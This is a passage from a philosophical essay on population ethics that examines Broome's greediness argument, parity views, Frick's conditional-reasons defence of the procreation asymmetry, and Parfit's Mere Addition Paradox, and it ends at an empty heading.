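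### Limiting the damage

Qizilbash has tried to limit how greedy neutrality can be. On his account, parity is a kind of rough equality, so a significant change to one of two options that are on a par usually makes one better than the other. He tentatively suggested extending this to cases where adding people makes others worse off. An addition that is on a par with the status quo could then cancel small losses but never justify a significant sacrifice. Neutrality would still be greedy, but not implausibly so.

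In Broome's example, however, the man's loss of 20 looks significant. If that loss makes C worse than A, and C is better than B, then B is worse than A, so adding the woman at 30 is not neutral. The suggestion therefore requires a neutral range too narrow to include both 30 and 70, as you would expect if the neutral lives are all "merely satisfactory".

Even then, adding many people causes a problem. Suppose the range runs from 30 to 40, and we add ten people at 30 to a world containing the man at 80. We then raise all ten to 40 and lower the man to 50. The total rises by 70, the worst-off people gain, and welfare is more equal, so this is plausibly an improvement. The final outcome is therefore not worse than the man alone at 80, though he has lost 30. To avoid this, Qizilbash would have to say that small gains to many people can't outweigh a large loss to one.

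Some people do believe that, and it weakens the argument from large-scale events. Rabinowicz describes a case in which two existing people fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred extra people rise from 1 to 3. He concedes that this change is less obviously an improvement, because each gain is so much smaller than each loss. Global warming may be similar if the deaths it causes are weighed against small benefits to a great many others.

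Broome replied to Qizilbash that in the warming examples the sacrifice is significant. Qizilbash answers that his suggestion would then not treat the extra people as neutral, and he doubts whether it makes sense to extend his view beyond pure additions. But almost every real decision that adds people also affects those who already exist. A view limited to pure additions avoids the objection but doesn't cover such decisions.

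### Broome's alternative has the same problem

On Broome's own theory there is only one neutral level, but its location is vague. Suppose it could be anywhere from 20 to 90. In the example, C is better than A if the level is below 50 and worse if it is above 50, so it is indeterminate whether the man's loss has made things worse. Rabinowicz points out that this indeterminacy spreads to large-scale events just as parity does, and he asks whether it is any more credible to call the badness of warming indeterminate than to call warming incommensurable with its absence. In *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality* (2007), Qizilbash likewise argues that an account based on parity may fit Broome's intuitions no worse than Broome's own view does.

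Broome accepts that vagueness is just as greedy, but he doesn't offer it as an interpretation of neutrality, so nothing he calls neutral behaves as neutral things shouldn't. That is a fair reply to the charge about the meaning of "neutral", but it doesn't help with the practical charge. Broome himself says that once we abandon the intuition, we have no right to assume that warming is bad just because it will kill many millions of people, since its effects on population might be good enough to outweigh the killing. If it is absurd to be unable to say that warming is bad, the absurdity counts against his own position too.

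Broome also considers whether we could shrink the problem by giving less weight to welfare the later it comes. Most effects on population lie far in the future, so even a modest discount rate would make them negligible. He rejects this solution because the problem has no essential connection with time, and would be just as great if the population changed very quickly. He adds that a rate high enough to help would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War.

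### Neutrality about what we must do

Broome ends with a concession that may matter more than any of these replies. Even if creating a happy child makes the world better, a couple may have no moral responsibility to do so. He suggests that the same might hold for global warming. Its effect on population may make it very good or very bad, but we may have no responsibility towards population and so be entitled to ignore that effect. The intuition of neutrality would then survive as a claim about responsibility, and we could again condemn warming for the deaths it causes.

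This avoids the greediness argument, because each of that argument's steps is about which outcome is better. Suppose that you may choose either A or B, that you must choose C over B because the woman exists either way, and that you must choose A over C because you may not take 20 from the man to create somebody. These claims are about what you may or must do in three different choices, so the transitivity of "better than" does not make them contradictory.

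The concession still needs a lot of work. We can't be entitled to ignore everyone whose existence depends on what we do, because that would include most of the people whom warming will kill a century from now, who would never have been born if we had chosen a different policy. Any permission would have to let us ignore how many people there are but not how well their lives go. Frick would also object to the idea that we could have no reason to do something that would make the world better. Broome can reply that a couple has some reason to have the child but no duty to, though most people who find neutrality attractive think there isn't even a reason.

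### The claims that cannot all be true

Broome's argument is easiest to assess as a set of claims that conflict. In a report of a lecture that Broome gave at Harvard, Shin (2003), in *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, sets out the contradiction like this: C is worse than A, B is worse than C, so B is worse than A, although B was supposed to be neither better nor worse. Spelled out in full, with the assumption about menus that the argument takes for granted, the claims are:

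1. **There is a neutral range that includes 30.** Adding the woman at 30, with no other change, makes the world neither better nor worse, so B is not worse than A.
2. **C is better than B.** The same people exist in both, and the woman's gain of 40 outweighs the man's loss of 20.
3. **A is better than C.** The man is worse off in C, and the addition of the woman at 70 does not make up for his loss.
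4. **"Better than" is transitive.** If A is better than C and C is better than B, then A is better than B.
5. **Comparisons ignore the menu.** Whether one outcome is better than another does not depend on which other outcomes are available.

Broome gives up the neutral range. Rabinowicz and Qizilbash give up the claim that A is better than C. The contradiction also depends on the claim about menus, which is easy to overlook. We judge A against B by imagining a choice without C, and C against B by imagining a choice without A. Transitivity can combine these judgments only if they all remain true when A, B and C are all available.

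## What conditional reasons say about the three options

Broome, Rabinowicz and Qizilbash first argue about which outcomes are better, then ask what follows for people who have to choose. Frick starts with the reasons we have when we could create someone and uses them to rank the outcomes. He set out the theory in his 2014 dissertation and returned to it in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020).

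He thinks earlier defenders of the procreation asymmetry went wrong by asking whose welfare counts. Presentists count only people who exist now. This gives you no reason to create H, but also no reason to avoid creating a miserable child, who doesn't exist yet either. Asymmetrical necessitarians count everyone's misery, but count happiness only if it belongs to people who will exist whatever you do. That gives both halves of the asymmetry. But whether H or L exists depends on you, so neither one's happiness counts, and you have no reason to prefer H to L.

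Actualists count only the people who will exist, given what you do. If you create L, H never exists, so the better life H would have had can't make your choice wrong. Actualism also leads to strange dilemmas. Frick imagines that you must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50. Whichever one you create, only that person's suffering counts, so you should have created the other.

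His own theory leaves nobody out, and changes the way in which welfare counts.

### Welfare matters because people matter

Many utilitarians think of welfare as something to promote, so the more of it there is, the better. Making existing people happier and adding happy people are then two ways of promoting it. Frick points out that we don't think of most other values like this. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create people merely so that they could treat one another justly. If we had reason to create them, we could never achieve perfect justice, because we could always add more people who act justly. Narveson saw that promises work in a similar way. You have a reason not to make a promise you would break, but no reason to make one merely because you would keep it.

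Frick's explanation is that welfare matters because people matter, and that utilitarians have this the wrong way round. People matter because they have moral status, which depends on their properties. He thinks the relevant properties are having a good of one's own and being able to respond to reasons and choose ends, though his argument would work with other properties. Someone who never exists has no properties, and so no moral status.

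If you choose N, the person you might have created is not happy, but there is nobody for whose sake this could matter. Frick argues that if you had a reason to create that person, it would matter that you had ignored it. Since it doesn't matter, you had no such reason.

He then introduces standards, which are tests that apply to an outcome only if something in that outcome makes them apply. If you promise to walk a neighbour's dog tomorrow, that creates a standard you will either meet or fail, but if you promise nothing, there is no standard to meet. The same holds when only your own interests are at stake. Anyone who climbs Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, so lacking one is a reason to stay at home, but having one doesn't give you a reason to climb.

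On this theory, creating a person makes a new standard apply to you, which is how well that person's life goes. You fail it if the life is not worth living. If you create nobody, the standard does not apply. *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized* (Aaron 2022) explains the idea in terms of claims: creating a person gives that person a claim on you, much as making a promise gives the promisee one, and you have reason to satisfy the claims you create.

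### The three requirements

Frick derives three principles from this picture:

- **Threshold Requirement.** You have a reason to see to it that, if you create a person, that person's life is at least worth living.
- **Maximization Requirement.** If you could create the same person at either of two welfare levels, both worth living, you have a reason to choose the higher level rather than the lower, if you create that person at all.
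- **Selection Requirement.** If you could create either of two different people, both with lives worth living, you have a reason to create the one who would be better off rather than the other, if you create anyone at all.

Frick's Threshold Requirement gives you a reason, even before you create anyone, to ensure that if you create a person, that person's life is worth living. A couple who know that any child of theirs would die in agony from an incurable disease can comply by not conceiving. If the reason arose only once they had created a person, the requirement would give them no reason not to conceive.

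He still has to explain how a reason of this form becomes a plain reason not to have the child. Logicians are usually wary of such steps. It is necessarily true that if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass. But when there happens to be water in the glass, it doesn't follow that the glass necessarily has something in it. Frick therefore adopts two limited rules, following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan:

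1. If you are certain to create the person, and can no longer change this, you have a reason to make the life worth living.
2. If you can't make the life worth living, and can't change this, you have a reason not to create the person.

Suppose the only being you could create would have a welfare of −20 whatever you did. The rule about lives you can't make worth living gives you a reason not to create it. But neither rule gives you a reason to create H. You could make H's life worth living, so you can comply with the requirement by creating H or by creating nobody.

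Aaron notes a gap in this derivation. The rule applies only when nothing you could do would make the life worth living, but the asymmetry should arguably also cover lives that will foreseeably turn out badly. If parents could look after a child well but know that they won't, they have a strong reason not to have the child, and the rule doesn't provide it. Frick could add a rule about what people will foreseeably do, but he would have to defend it separately.

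The Maximization Requirement rests on the idea that you can meet a standard to a greater or lesser degree. Edmund Hillary's 1953 mask and a modern one might both be good enough for Everest. If you are going to climb, you have a reason to take the modern mask, but owning it gives you no reason to climb. The reason to take the modern mask is contrastive, meaning it is a reason to do one thing rather than another. In Broome's case with one extra person, you have a contrastive reason to create the fifth person at 80 rather than 40. Frick allows that such reasons may weaken as lives get better, so that other considerations outweigh them more easily.

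The Selection Requirement is harder to derive, because H and L make different standards apply, and you would meet the standard either way. Frick appeals to a more general principle. Suppose you could either make a promise to one person and mostly keep it, or make the same kind of promise to someone else and keep it completely. He thinks you have a reason to make the promise you would keep completely, even though you needn't make either.

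His deeper explanation is that once a person exists, we have reason to want their life to go as well as possible in absolute terms, even if it could not have gone better for them. If you create L at 40, there is something to regret for L's own sake, although L could never have had a better life. There is less to regret about H at 80, so creating H brings the world closer to how you would ideally want it.

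The words "in absolute terms" are needed to rule out measuring each life against its own limit. Suppose that 40 is the best life L could have, whereas H will get 80 but could have had 100. By that measure, L would fully meet its standard and H would not, so you would have a reason to create L. The 2014 version of the requirement prevents this by comparing welfare levels directly. Under the 2020 version, you should create the person for whom you can better satisfy the standard, which is easier to misread in this way.

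But an absolute scale is awkward when the beings are very different. If a contented hen has as good a life as any hen could, it seems odd to regret, for the hen's sake, that its life isn't as rich as a human's. The Selection Requirement is most convincing when both lives are of the same kind, like those of the two children Clare could have.

### What you may choose from each menu

Frick's requirements are about reasons, and he doesn't think it is always wrong to act against the stronger reason. Some acts go beyond duty, and you may have most reason to do them without being wrong not to. To get from his requirements to verdicts about what you may do, we have to add that H costs nobody anything and that nothing else is at stake, so you have no excuse for choosing L over H. With that addition, the verdicts are:

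| Menu | What the requirements imply | What you may choose |
|---|---|---|
| N, L | L's life is worth living, and there is no reason to create L | N or L |
| N, H | H's life is worth living, and there is no reason to create H | N or H |
| L, H | The Selection Requirement favours H over L | H only |
| N, L, H | The Selection Requirement favours H over L, and there is no reason to choose H over N | N or H |

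Most people reach these verdicts intuitively. The last row holds because a reason to choose H rather than L needn't be a reason to choose H rather than N. Frick contrasts this with benefiting people who already exist. Suppose you could give one person a small benefit or another a large one. You have a reason to give the large benefit rather than the small one, but you also have a reason to give either rather than do nothing, so doing nothing would be wrong if helping required no sacrifice. With H and L, your only reason is to choose H rather than L, and it doesn't apply if you create nobody.

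The theory thus avoids both of McMahan's readings of "worse for people". It gives you an objection to L, which the narrow reading doesn't, but not the broad reading's objection to N.

### From reasons to better and worse

In the dissertation, Frick uses these conclusions to rank the outcomes. He proposes that one available outcome is better than another if, and because, someone who knew all the facts would have overall reason to bring it about rather than the other. He builds on T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of value, on which to call something good is to say that its other properties give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways.

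H is then better than L, because you have a reason to choose H over L. You have no reason to choose either N or H over the other, so neither is better. They aren't exactly equal either, because on Frick's theory you would still have no reason either way if welfare in H rose from 80 to 100 or beyond, or fell to 40. So N is on a par with H, and by the same reasoning with L.

Rabinowicz reaches the same ranking by treating every threshold in a range as permissible. But he assumes the range, whereas Frick explains the parity by the absence of any reason to choose one option over the other. Frick's explanation also avoids his own objection that parity based on numbers would make a miserable life on a par with no life. The Threshold Requirement gives you a reason not to create a miserable life, so creating one is worse than creating nobody.

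However, this explanation doesn't remove the oddity that Bentham's Bulldog complains about. Frick applies his claim to every level of positive welfare, so creating Tim with a welfare level of a trillion is still only on a par with creating nobody. Frick can explain why the two options stay on a par however good Tim's life would be, but anyone who finds that result incredible may take it as evidence against the explanation.

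Frick says that when all three options are open, creating the less happy being "exposes me to justified criticism", whereas creating nobody does not. Yet he thinks it would be too strong to say that L is worse than N. So on his view you shouldn't choose L, although it is no worse than N, which you may choose.

That is unusual but not contradictory. The criticism of L is that you could have chosen H, and you can answer it only by giving a reason not to choose H. Someone might object that you have a reason to choose N over L if L is open to criticism and N isn't. On Frick's account of "better", L would then be worse than N. To avoid this, he has to say that the criticism gives you a reason to switch to H but not to N. This would be easier to accept if he never let such comparisons depend on which options are available, but he lets a similar one do so in his solution to the Mere Addition Paradox.

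### Forbidding L while allowing N

L is no worse for anyone than N, so it can seem perverse to forbid L and allow N. Someone who wants to create L but isn't willing to create H apparently has to create nobody, although this helps no one. Joe Horton raised a similar problem, the All or Nothing Problem, in 2017, and Pummer discusses it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019).

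In Horton's case, two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, lose your arms saving one child, or lose your arms saving both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because you could save both with the same sacrifice. Horton adds the principle that you ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It follows that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. So if you dislike one of the children and won't save both, it seems you ought to let both die.

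In Horton's solution, what you ought to do depends on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to lose your arms, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't save both, you ought to save one. Pummer points out that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond duty, because anyone willing to make the sacrifice isn't permitted to refuse it.

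This solution would cause more trouble if extended to creating people. If being willing to create L meant that you had to create H, you could no longer permissibly choose N. Couples willing to have a child would have a duty to have one, which defenders of the first judgment deny.

Pummer rejects Horton's principle instead, using a more extreme case. You can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another that saves the same hundred and another child's foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in terrible pain. You may do nothing, and it would be wrong to save the hundred children and needlessly let the other child lose a foot. But it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

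He concludes that a wrong act can still be permissible if you won't do something better. Saving one child is wrong, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. The same goes for the three options: creating L is wrong, but if you aren't going to create H, you may create L or nobody. This view also fits Frick's claim that L is no worse than N.

The comparison with rescue helps Frick by showing that doing nothing and choosing the best option can both be permissible while choosing the middle option is wrong, so this pattern can't be a mistake peculiar to population ethics. But in the rescue cases you may do nothing only because helping requires such a great sacrifice. Pummer finds it plausible that if you could save the children without any sacrifice, you ought to save both, and that if you didn't save both, you ought to save one. Creating H requires no sacrifice, yet N is supposed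 to be permissible. The rescue cases can't explain that, so Frick needs his argument that there is no reason to create H.

### Whether the theory explains the asymmetry

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones. But they argue that it can explain the asymmetry only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the original one. They also argue that stating the reason as a reason to make an "if" statement true doesn't help.

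Frick acknowledges that standards are themselves asymmetrical, since you have a reason to avoid an outcome that fails one but no reason to bring about an outcome that passes. He says that relying on standards alone would beg the question, so he needs a separate argument that we have no reason to create happy people.

The "if" statement in the Threshold Requirement has the same feature. "If you create a person, that person's life is worth living" is false only when you create somebody whose life is not worth living. A reason to keep the statement true is therefore just a reason to avoid creating such lives. It leaves open whether you also have a reason to create happy ones.

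Aaron constructs a rival conditional reason, a reason to make it false that if you create a person, you don't make that person happy. The only way to make that statement false is to create a person and make them happy, so this reason gives you a reason to create H. It is just as conditional in form as Frick's, so the choice between the two can't depend on their logical form.

Aaron argues that the comparison with promises can't settle the question. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies whether or not you promise to. Making and keeping the promise produces nothing good beyond the cookies, while making and breaking it would do some harm. So someone who thinks we should promote whatever is good can agree that there is no reason to make promises just to keep them. But creating a happy person does add something good for someone. The comparison would count against promoting welfare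 only if keeping promises were good in itself.

He gives a similar answer about justice. Perhaps injustice is bad and justice is merely its absence. We would then have no reason to create just people, even if we had reason to create happy ones. Or perhaps justice matters only because it makes lives go better. In that case, the claim that we have no reason to create just people only repeats the disputed claim about welfare. A defender of the asymmetry could reply that justice is good in some further way, but that would need an argument, which the example was meant to supply.

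Frick added an example in 2020 to support preferring H over L. You can employ either of two people for the same money, or nobody. Both would take home an adequate wage, but one would take home less because they live in a country with high taxes. If you employ someone, Frick thinks, you have a reason to choose the person who would take home more, even if the total amount of good done is the same.

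Aaron suspects that people agree because they dislike greedy governments or care more about an identifiable employee than about anonymous taxpayers. To remove these influences, he imagines two freelance designers who would take home $4,000 and $5,000, both clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's, and prices are otherwise the same on average. So each would have $2,000 left over, and they would be equally well off. In Aaron's experience, people then say it makes no difference whom you employ.

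Frick could reply that the larger payment isn't more adequate, since it buys no more, but this makes the adequacy of a wage depend on how much good it does, and the example was supposed to show that something else matters. I think the Selection Requirement can survive without this support, because the judgment that Clare should wait is stronger than any judgment about freelance designers. But Frick loses evidence that the requirement follows from a more general truth about standards.

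### Acting for someone's sake

This reasoning depends heavily on the argument that there is nobody for whose sake we could create H. In Aaron's reconstruction, Frick begins from the claim that reasons to benefit people are reasons to act for their sake. He then argues that you have a reason to avoid creating a miserable person, because you can do that for the person's sake, but no such reason to create a happy person, because you can't do that for the person's sake.

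Aaron replies that "for someone's sake" has two meanings. In the thin sense, you act for people's sake if you act because of what is good or bad for them, rather than what is good for the universe. You can then refrain from creating a miserable person for their sake. But, as McMahan suggested to Aaron in correspondence, you can also create a happy person for their sake, because that life would be good for them. In the thick sense, you can act only for the sake of somebody who exists, as you might for a friend. You then can't create a happy person for their sake, but it seems you can't refrain from creating a miserable person for their sake either.

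Frick explains the reason against creating a miserable person by distinguishing the reasons we have in a situation from the reasons we have against bringing that situation about. A child who doesn't exist, and never will if we act rightly, can still give us a reason against the outcome in which that child exists and suffers. But this seems to allow a happy child to give us a reason in favour of the outcome in which that child exists and flourishes, since that child also doesn't exist now but would exist in the outcome.

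Critics have also applied the original argument to the opposite case, a miserable child. If you don't create the child, there is nobody for whose sake it could matter that the child isn't suffering. The reasoning meant to show that you have no reason to create H would therefore also show that you have no reason to avoid creating the miserable child. But you clearly do have one, so the fact that a person doesn't exist in one outcome can't show that you had no reason to choose another in which they do.

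The best reply probably appeals to complaints. A miserable child can complain about being created, but there is nobody to complain if you create nobody. If all our reasons to benefit people come from possible complaints, the asymmetry follows. But a happy child could be grateful for existing, and we would need to know why gratitude doesn't count. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer notes the possible objection that person-affecting views rely on this asymmetry between complaints and gratitude.

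So Frick has shown that the three judgments are consistent, and has traced them to a recognisable idea about why welfare matters. But he hasn't given anyone who thinks H's happiness counts in favour of creating H a reason to change their mind.

### Reasons that permit without requiring

You can agree that H's happiness counts in favour of creating H and still hold that you may choose N. Pummer's treatment of rescue suggests how. It relies on the idea that a consideration can justify an act without making it a duty. The prospect of dying in the coals makes it permissible not to save the hundred children, though you would do nothing wrong by sacrificing yourself. A rival to Frick's theory applies this idea to creating people, holding that the suffering in a possible life can require you not to create it, while the happiness in that life can justify creating it without requiring you to.

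Happiness needs some role of this kind, because almost every life contains some suffering. Suppose H's life would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, for a welfare of 80. If the suffering counted against creating H and the happiness didn't count at all, it would be wrong to create H, or almost anyone else. If the happiness can justify the suffering, you may create H. It remains wrong to create a life with 30 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, because there isn't enough happiness to justify the suffering. You may always choose N, because happiness never requires you to create anybody.

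The choice between H and L now depends on why L is worse off. If L's life would contain 90 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, you must choose H because L would suffer more. L's happiness can't justify the extra suffering, since H would have even more happiness. The view then gives the same verdicts as Frick's on all four menus. But if L's life would contain 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, L would suffer no more than H and would just have less happiness, so nothing requires you to choose H. Parfit's Clare is in this position and need not wait on this view, because her first child's disease does no harm before it kills at forty.

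The difference is large when a choice affects many people. Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would lead to much higher welfare for the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. The policy would also change who those later people are. If we extend the Selection Requirement to whole populations of the same size, all of their extra welfare counts in favour of the policy. On the rival view, the policy can be a duty only because of the suffering it prevents, so if business as usual would merely give later people shorter or less happy lives, we could permissibly continue with it.

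## Three outcomes that seem to rank in a circle

Frick ranks H above L and N on a par with both, so his ranking isn't circular. Other cases are harder for anyone who wants to stay neutral about adding happy people, because the natural judgments about each pair of outcomes don't combine into a ranking. The best known of these is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Broome's case of the man and the woman is a small version of it.

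### Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox

In outcome A, ten billion people all have very good lives. A+ contains the same people, just as well off, and another ten billion who are much worse off but whose lives are still well worth living. B contains the same twenty billion people as A+, and everyone's welfare is above the A+ average but below that of its better-off group. These numbers are only illustrative, since Parfit used blocks of different heights.

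| Outcome | First ten billion | Second ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 each | do not exist |
| A+ | 80 each | 40 each |
| B | 65 each | 65 each |

Parfit found three judgments very plausible:

- B is better than A+.
- A is better than B.
- A+ is not worse than A.

Hardly anyone disputes that B is better than A+. Average welfare rises from 60 to 65, the worst-off people gain 25 each, and the inequality disappears. Theories based on total welfare and theories based on equality disagree about much else, but both imply that B is better.

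A seems better than B because everyone in B, including the people who exist in both outcomes, is worse off than everyone in A. B's only advantage is that more people exist, which a defender of neutrality doesn't count.

Parfit calls the change from A to A+ mere addition. The extra people have lives worth living, they affect nobody else, and their existence involves no injustice. A+ has lower average welfare than A, but Frick points out that if average welfare were what mattered, adding someone in slightly less agony would improve a world full of people in agony. A+ is also less equal than A. Parfit replies that avoiding inequality makes an outcome better if we do it by making somebody better off, but not if the only way to do it is for people with worthwhile lives never to exist.

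If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the third judgment. Giving up the judgment that A is better than B has a worse consequence, the Repugnant Conclusion. If B is better than A, we can add another group to B and level everyone out again at slightly lower welfare, and by the same reasoning the result is better than B. Repeating these steps enough times brings us to that conclusion, without assuming that a larger total of welfare is better.

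These judgments don't form a full circle, because A+ is only supposed to be no worse than A. They would form one if the first ten billion had 81 each in A+. A+ would then be better than A for everyone who exists in A, so A+ would seem better than A, B better than A+, and A better than B.

### Francis's case

The philosopher Tomi Francis uses a similar set of outcomes to argue that it is good to create happy people. The outcomes are labelled P, Q and R here to avoid reusing letters.

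| Outcome | One hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 each | do not exist |
| Q | 41 each | 41 each |
| R | 40 each | 100 each |

1. Q is better than P. The hundred gain 1 each, and the extra people have good lives.
2. R is better than Q. The hundred lose 1 each, and ten billion people gain 59 each.
3. So, by transitivity, R is better than P.

R differs from P only in having ten billion extra people with wonderful lives. If R is better than P, adding those people makes the world better.

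This argument is powerful because neither premise assumes that an extra person's happiness counts in favour of creating that person. Q's advantage over P is that it is better for people who exist anyway, and the ten billion exist in both Q and R. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan can apparently accept both premises.

A defender of Rabinowicz-style parity can deny that Q is better than P. On high enough thresholds within the neutral range, ten billion people at 41 count against Q by far more than the hundred gain, so P and Q are on a par. But the extra people then cancel a gain to everyone who already exists, which is again the greedy neutrality that Frick wants to avoid.

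### Circles within one menu and across several

Frick notices that each judgment about A, A+ and B is most convincing when we imagine a choice between just two outcomes. Written out in full, the judgments are:

- When you can choose only between A+ and B, B is better.
- When you can choose only between A and B, A is better.
- When you can choose only between A and A+, A+ is not worse.

These verdicts are about three different choices. They would be inconsistent if comparisons between outcomes had to stay the same whichever options were available, but they never require incompatible actions, because you face only one of the choices at a time.

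A circle within one menu would be much more serious than a circle across menus, which Frick calls "essentially innocuous" for someone deciding what to do. Suppose you could choose any of the three outcomes, and A+ was better than A, B better than A+, and A better than B. Whatever you chose, you would have more reason to choose something else, which philosophers call a rational dilemma. Frick thinks we have strong grounds to deny that outcomes within a single menu can be ranked this way, so he requires "better than" to be transitive within each menu.

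He then has to show that the judgments about pairs don't all survive when all three outcomes are available.

### Two questions to ask in order

Frick suggests reasoning about the choice between A, A+ and B by asking two questions:

1. If we bring about an outcome in which the extra people exist, should it be A+ or B?
2. Given that answer, do we have reason to bring about an outcome in which they exist, rather than A?

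The answer to the first question is B, for the reasons already given. That rules out A+ and leaves a choice between A and B. The first ten billion people would each lose 15 in B, which is a reason to choose A. On Frick's theory, the happiness of the second ten billion is no reason to create them, so there is no reason to choose B over A. Therefore A is better than B, B is better than A+, and by transitivity A is better than A+.

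Two of the three original judgments therefore hold whichever options are available. The third, that A+ is not worse than A, holds only when B is unavailable.

Frick also argues for this result without relying on transitivity. If A and A+ are the only options, we can tell the extra people in A+ that their lives are going as well as they could have. If B is available too, we can't tell them this, because we could have removed the inequality by making them better off, with a smaller loss to people who have twice as much. They would have a complaint of injustice, but nobody would if we chose A. Parfit's own explanation of why the inequality in A+ is harmless supports this, since it applies only when the sole alternative is for the extra people not to exist.

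We can ask the same two questions about Francis's case. If the ten billion exist, we should choose R over Q. The hundred have 40 in both P and R, and there is no reason to create the ten billion, so P and R are on a par. We may therefore choose P or R but not Q, just as we may choose N or H but not L.

However, Q can't be better than P when R is also available. If it were, R would be better than P, since R is better than Q. So Q is better than P when they are the only options, but stops being better when R is added. This is a larger change than the one in the Mere Addition Paradox, where A+ was never better than A.

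### Better as what there is more reason to bring about

These shifts would be impossible if an outcome's goodness depended only on what it contains, since making B available doesn't change who exists in A or A+ or how well off they are.

Frick rejects that assumption because he holds that one outcome is better than another only if we have more reason to bring it about, and that having more reason is what makes it better.

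He supports this with several points from other philosophers. Scanlon observes that once we have listed what gives us reason to admire a painting, such as its vivid colours and the artist's technique, adding that the painting is good gives us no further reason. Christine Korsgaard thinks the concept of goodness exists to mark the answers to practical problems. For outcomes, the problem is usually which one to bring about. If you have considered everything relevant and concluded that you should bring about one outcome rather than another, it is hard to see on what basis someone could deny that the world goes better if you do.

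A. C. Ewing, who held a similar view in the 1940s, thought it solved a problem for people who believe in duties. It seems wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five, yet strange that morality should require the worse outcome. If the better outcome is the one there is most reason to bring about, and the surgeon has most reason not to kill, then refusing to kill leads to the better outcome. This works only if an outcome includes the act that led to it as well as the state of the world afterwards, which is how Frick uses the word.

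The account allows menu-dependence because our reasons often depend on what other options we have. Whether the inequality in A+ is unjust depends on whether we could have prevented it without preventing anyone's existence. If injustice affects which outcome we have reason to choose, and our reasons determine which outcome is better, then adding B to the menu can make A+ worse than A.

Frick admits that his defence is brief for such a major claim. He says a fuller one would have to accommodate agent-relative reasons, which apply to some people and not others. Suppose a mother can save either her own child or two strangers, and has more reason to save her child. A stranger facing the same choice might have more reason to save the two. It would be odd to conclude that the mother makes the world go better by saving her child while the stranger makes it go better by saving the two.

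Parfit would also point to outcomes that nobody chooses. He considered the reply that we should stop ranking A, A+ and B and just ask which one we ought to bring about, and he thought this ignored the paradox. An earthquake that kills thousands is bad, though nobody acted wrongly. Frick answers that he isn't ignoring the question of which outcome is better, since on his account our reasons for choosing settle it. That is a fair reply when somebody has a choice. For the earthquake, he would have to ask what we would have reason to bring about if we could choose. But his rankings depend on which options are available, so the answer might change with the other options we imagined having.

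### The man and the woman again

Broome compared three outcomes. In the first, a man lives alone at a welfare level of 80. In the second, he is still at 80, and a woman also exists at 30. In the third, he is at 60 and she is at 70. Broome concluded that if adding the woman at 30 is neutral, the third outcome can't be worse than the first.

Frick can avoid this conclusion without giving up neutrality. If the woman is going to exist, there is reason to choose the outcome where she has 70. That leaves a choice between that outcome and the man alone at 80. The man's loss counts against creating her, and nothing counts in favour. So the man alone at 80 is best, followed by the pair at 60 and 70, and then the pair at 80 and 30. Adding the woman at 30 makes things worse because she could have had 70, though it would be neutral if she could not have lived at any other level.

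Frick therefore gives up only one of the five conflicting claims in Broome's argument, the one about menus. This lets him say that a flood that lowers a young woman's welfare and leaves her with no descendants makes things worse, because her loss is a reason to prevent it and the absence of her descendants is no reason to allow it. He can also say that a cure for every disease is an improvement even if it leads to the birth of an extra happy child.

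Frick also gives a shorter argument that A is better than B in Parfit's case, and compares it to Broome's. He splits the move from A to B into two changes. First, the first ten billion people fall from 80 to 65, which is clearly worse. Then the second ten billion are added, which doesn't make things better.

This doesn't follow if adding people leaves the world on a par with how it was, because something can be on a par with both a better option and a worse one. So the shorter argument can't refute a defender of parity on its own. It also needs the claim that the extra people's happiness gives no reason to prefer B, and anyone who thinks their happiness gives even a weak reason can still call A and B on a par.

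### Temkin's circle

Larry Temkin, who has written about the paradox since the 1980s, thinks it threatens transitivity more deeply. According to Frick, Temkin claims that some very plausible ideas about equality, including Parfit's, are inconsistent with transitivity, but not that we must abandon transitivity, since we could give up one of the three judgments instead.

On those ideas, as Temkin understands them, how bad an inequality is depends on the outcome you compare it with. The inequality in A+ is bad compared with B but not compared with A, and there is no fact about how bad it is in itself. Making B available would therefore not change how A+ compares with A. All three judgments would hold when all three outcomes are available, so the contradiction would remain.

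Frick replies that Temkin draws the wrong lesson from Parfit. The inequality in A+ is harmless only when the one way to avoid it is for the extra people not to exist. Whether that is so depends on all the available options, so when B is available the inequality counts against A+ in every comparison, including the one with A. He says the same about concern for the worst-off. The worst-off person has 40 in A+ and 80 in A, and this is regrettable if the extra people could have had 65, but not if they could have had no more than 40.

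This seems the better reading of Parfit, but both Temkin's reading and Frick's let the same inequality count differently in different settings. In *Is equality essentially comparative?*, Weber (2007) rejects Temkin's account of how equality works, and with it this argument against transitivity. Anyone who thinks that inequality is bad whatever the alternatives will probably say that A+ is worse than A even when B is unavailable. That would resolve the paradox by giving up the third judgment, but it would imply that adding people with good lives who affect nobody else can make the world worse.

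Some of Temkin's arguments against transitivity don't involve creating people. Some of these concern a long series of outcomes in which each seems better than the one before, although the last seems worse than the first. Frick finds these cases suggestive and doesn't try to answer them. Nebel (2018) objects that if the outcomes in the series mix good and bad experiences, the same reasoning implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that isn't good. That is much harder to accept than the abstract claim that transitivity fails.

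### Choosing without ranking everything

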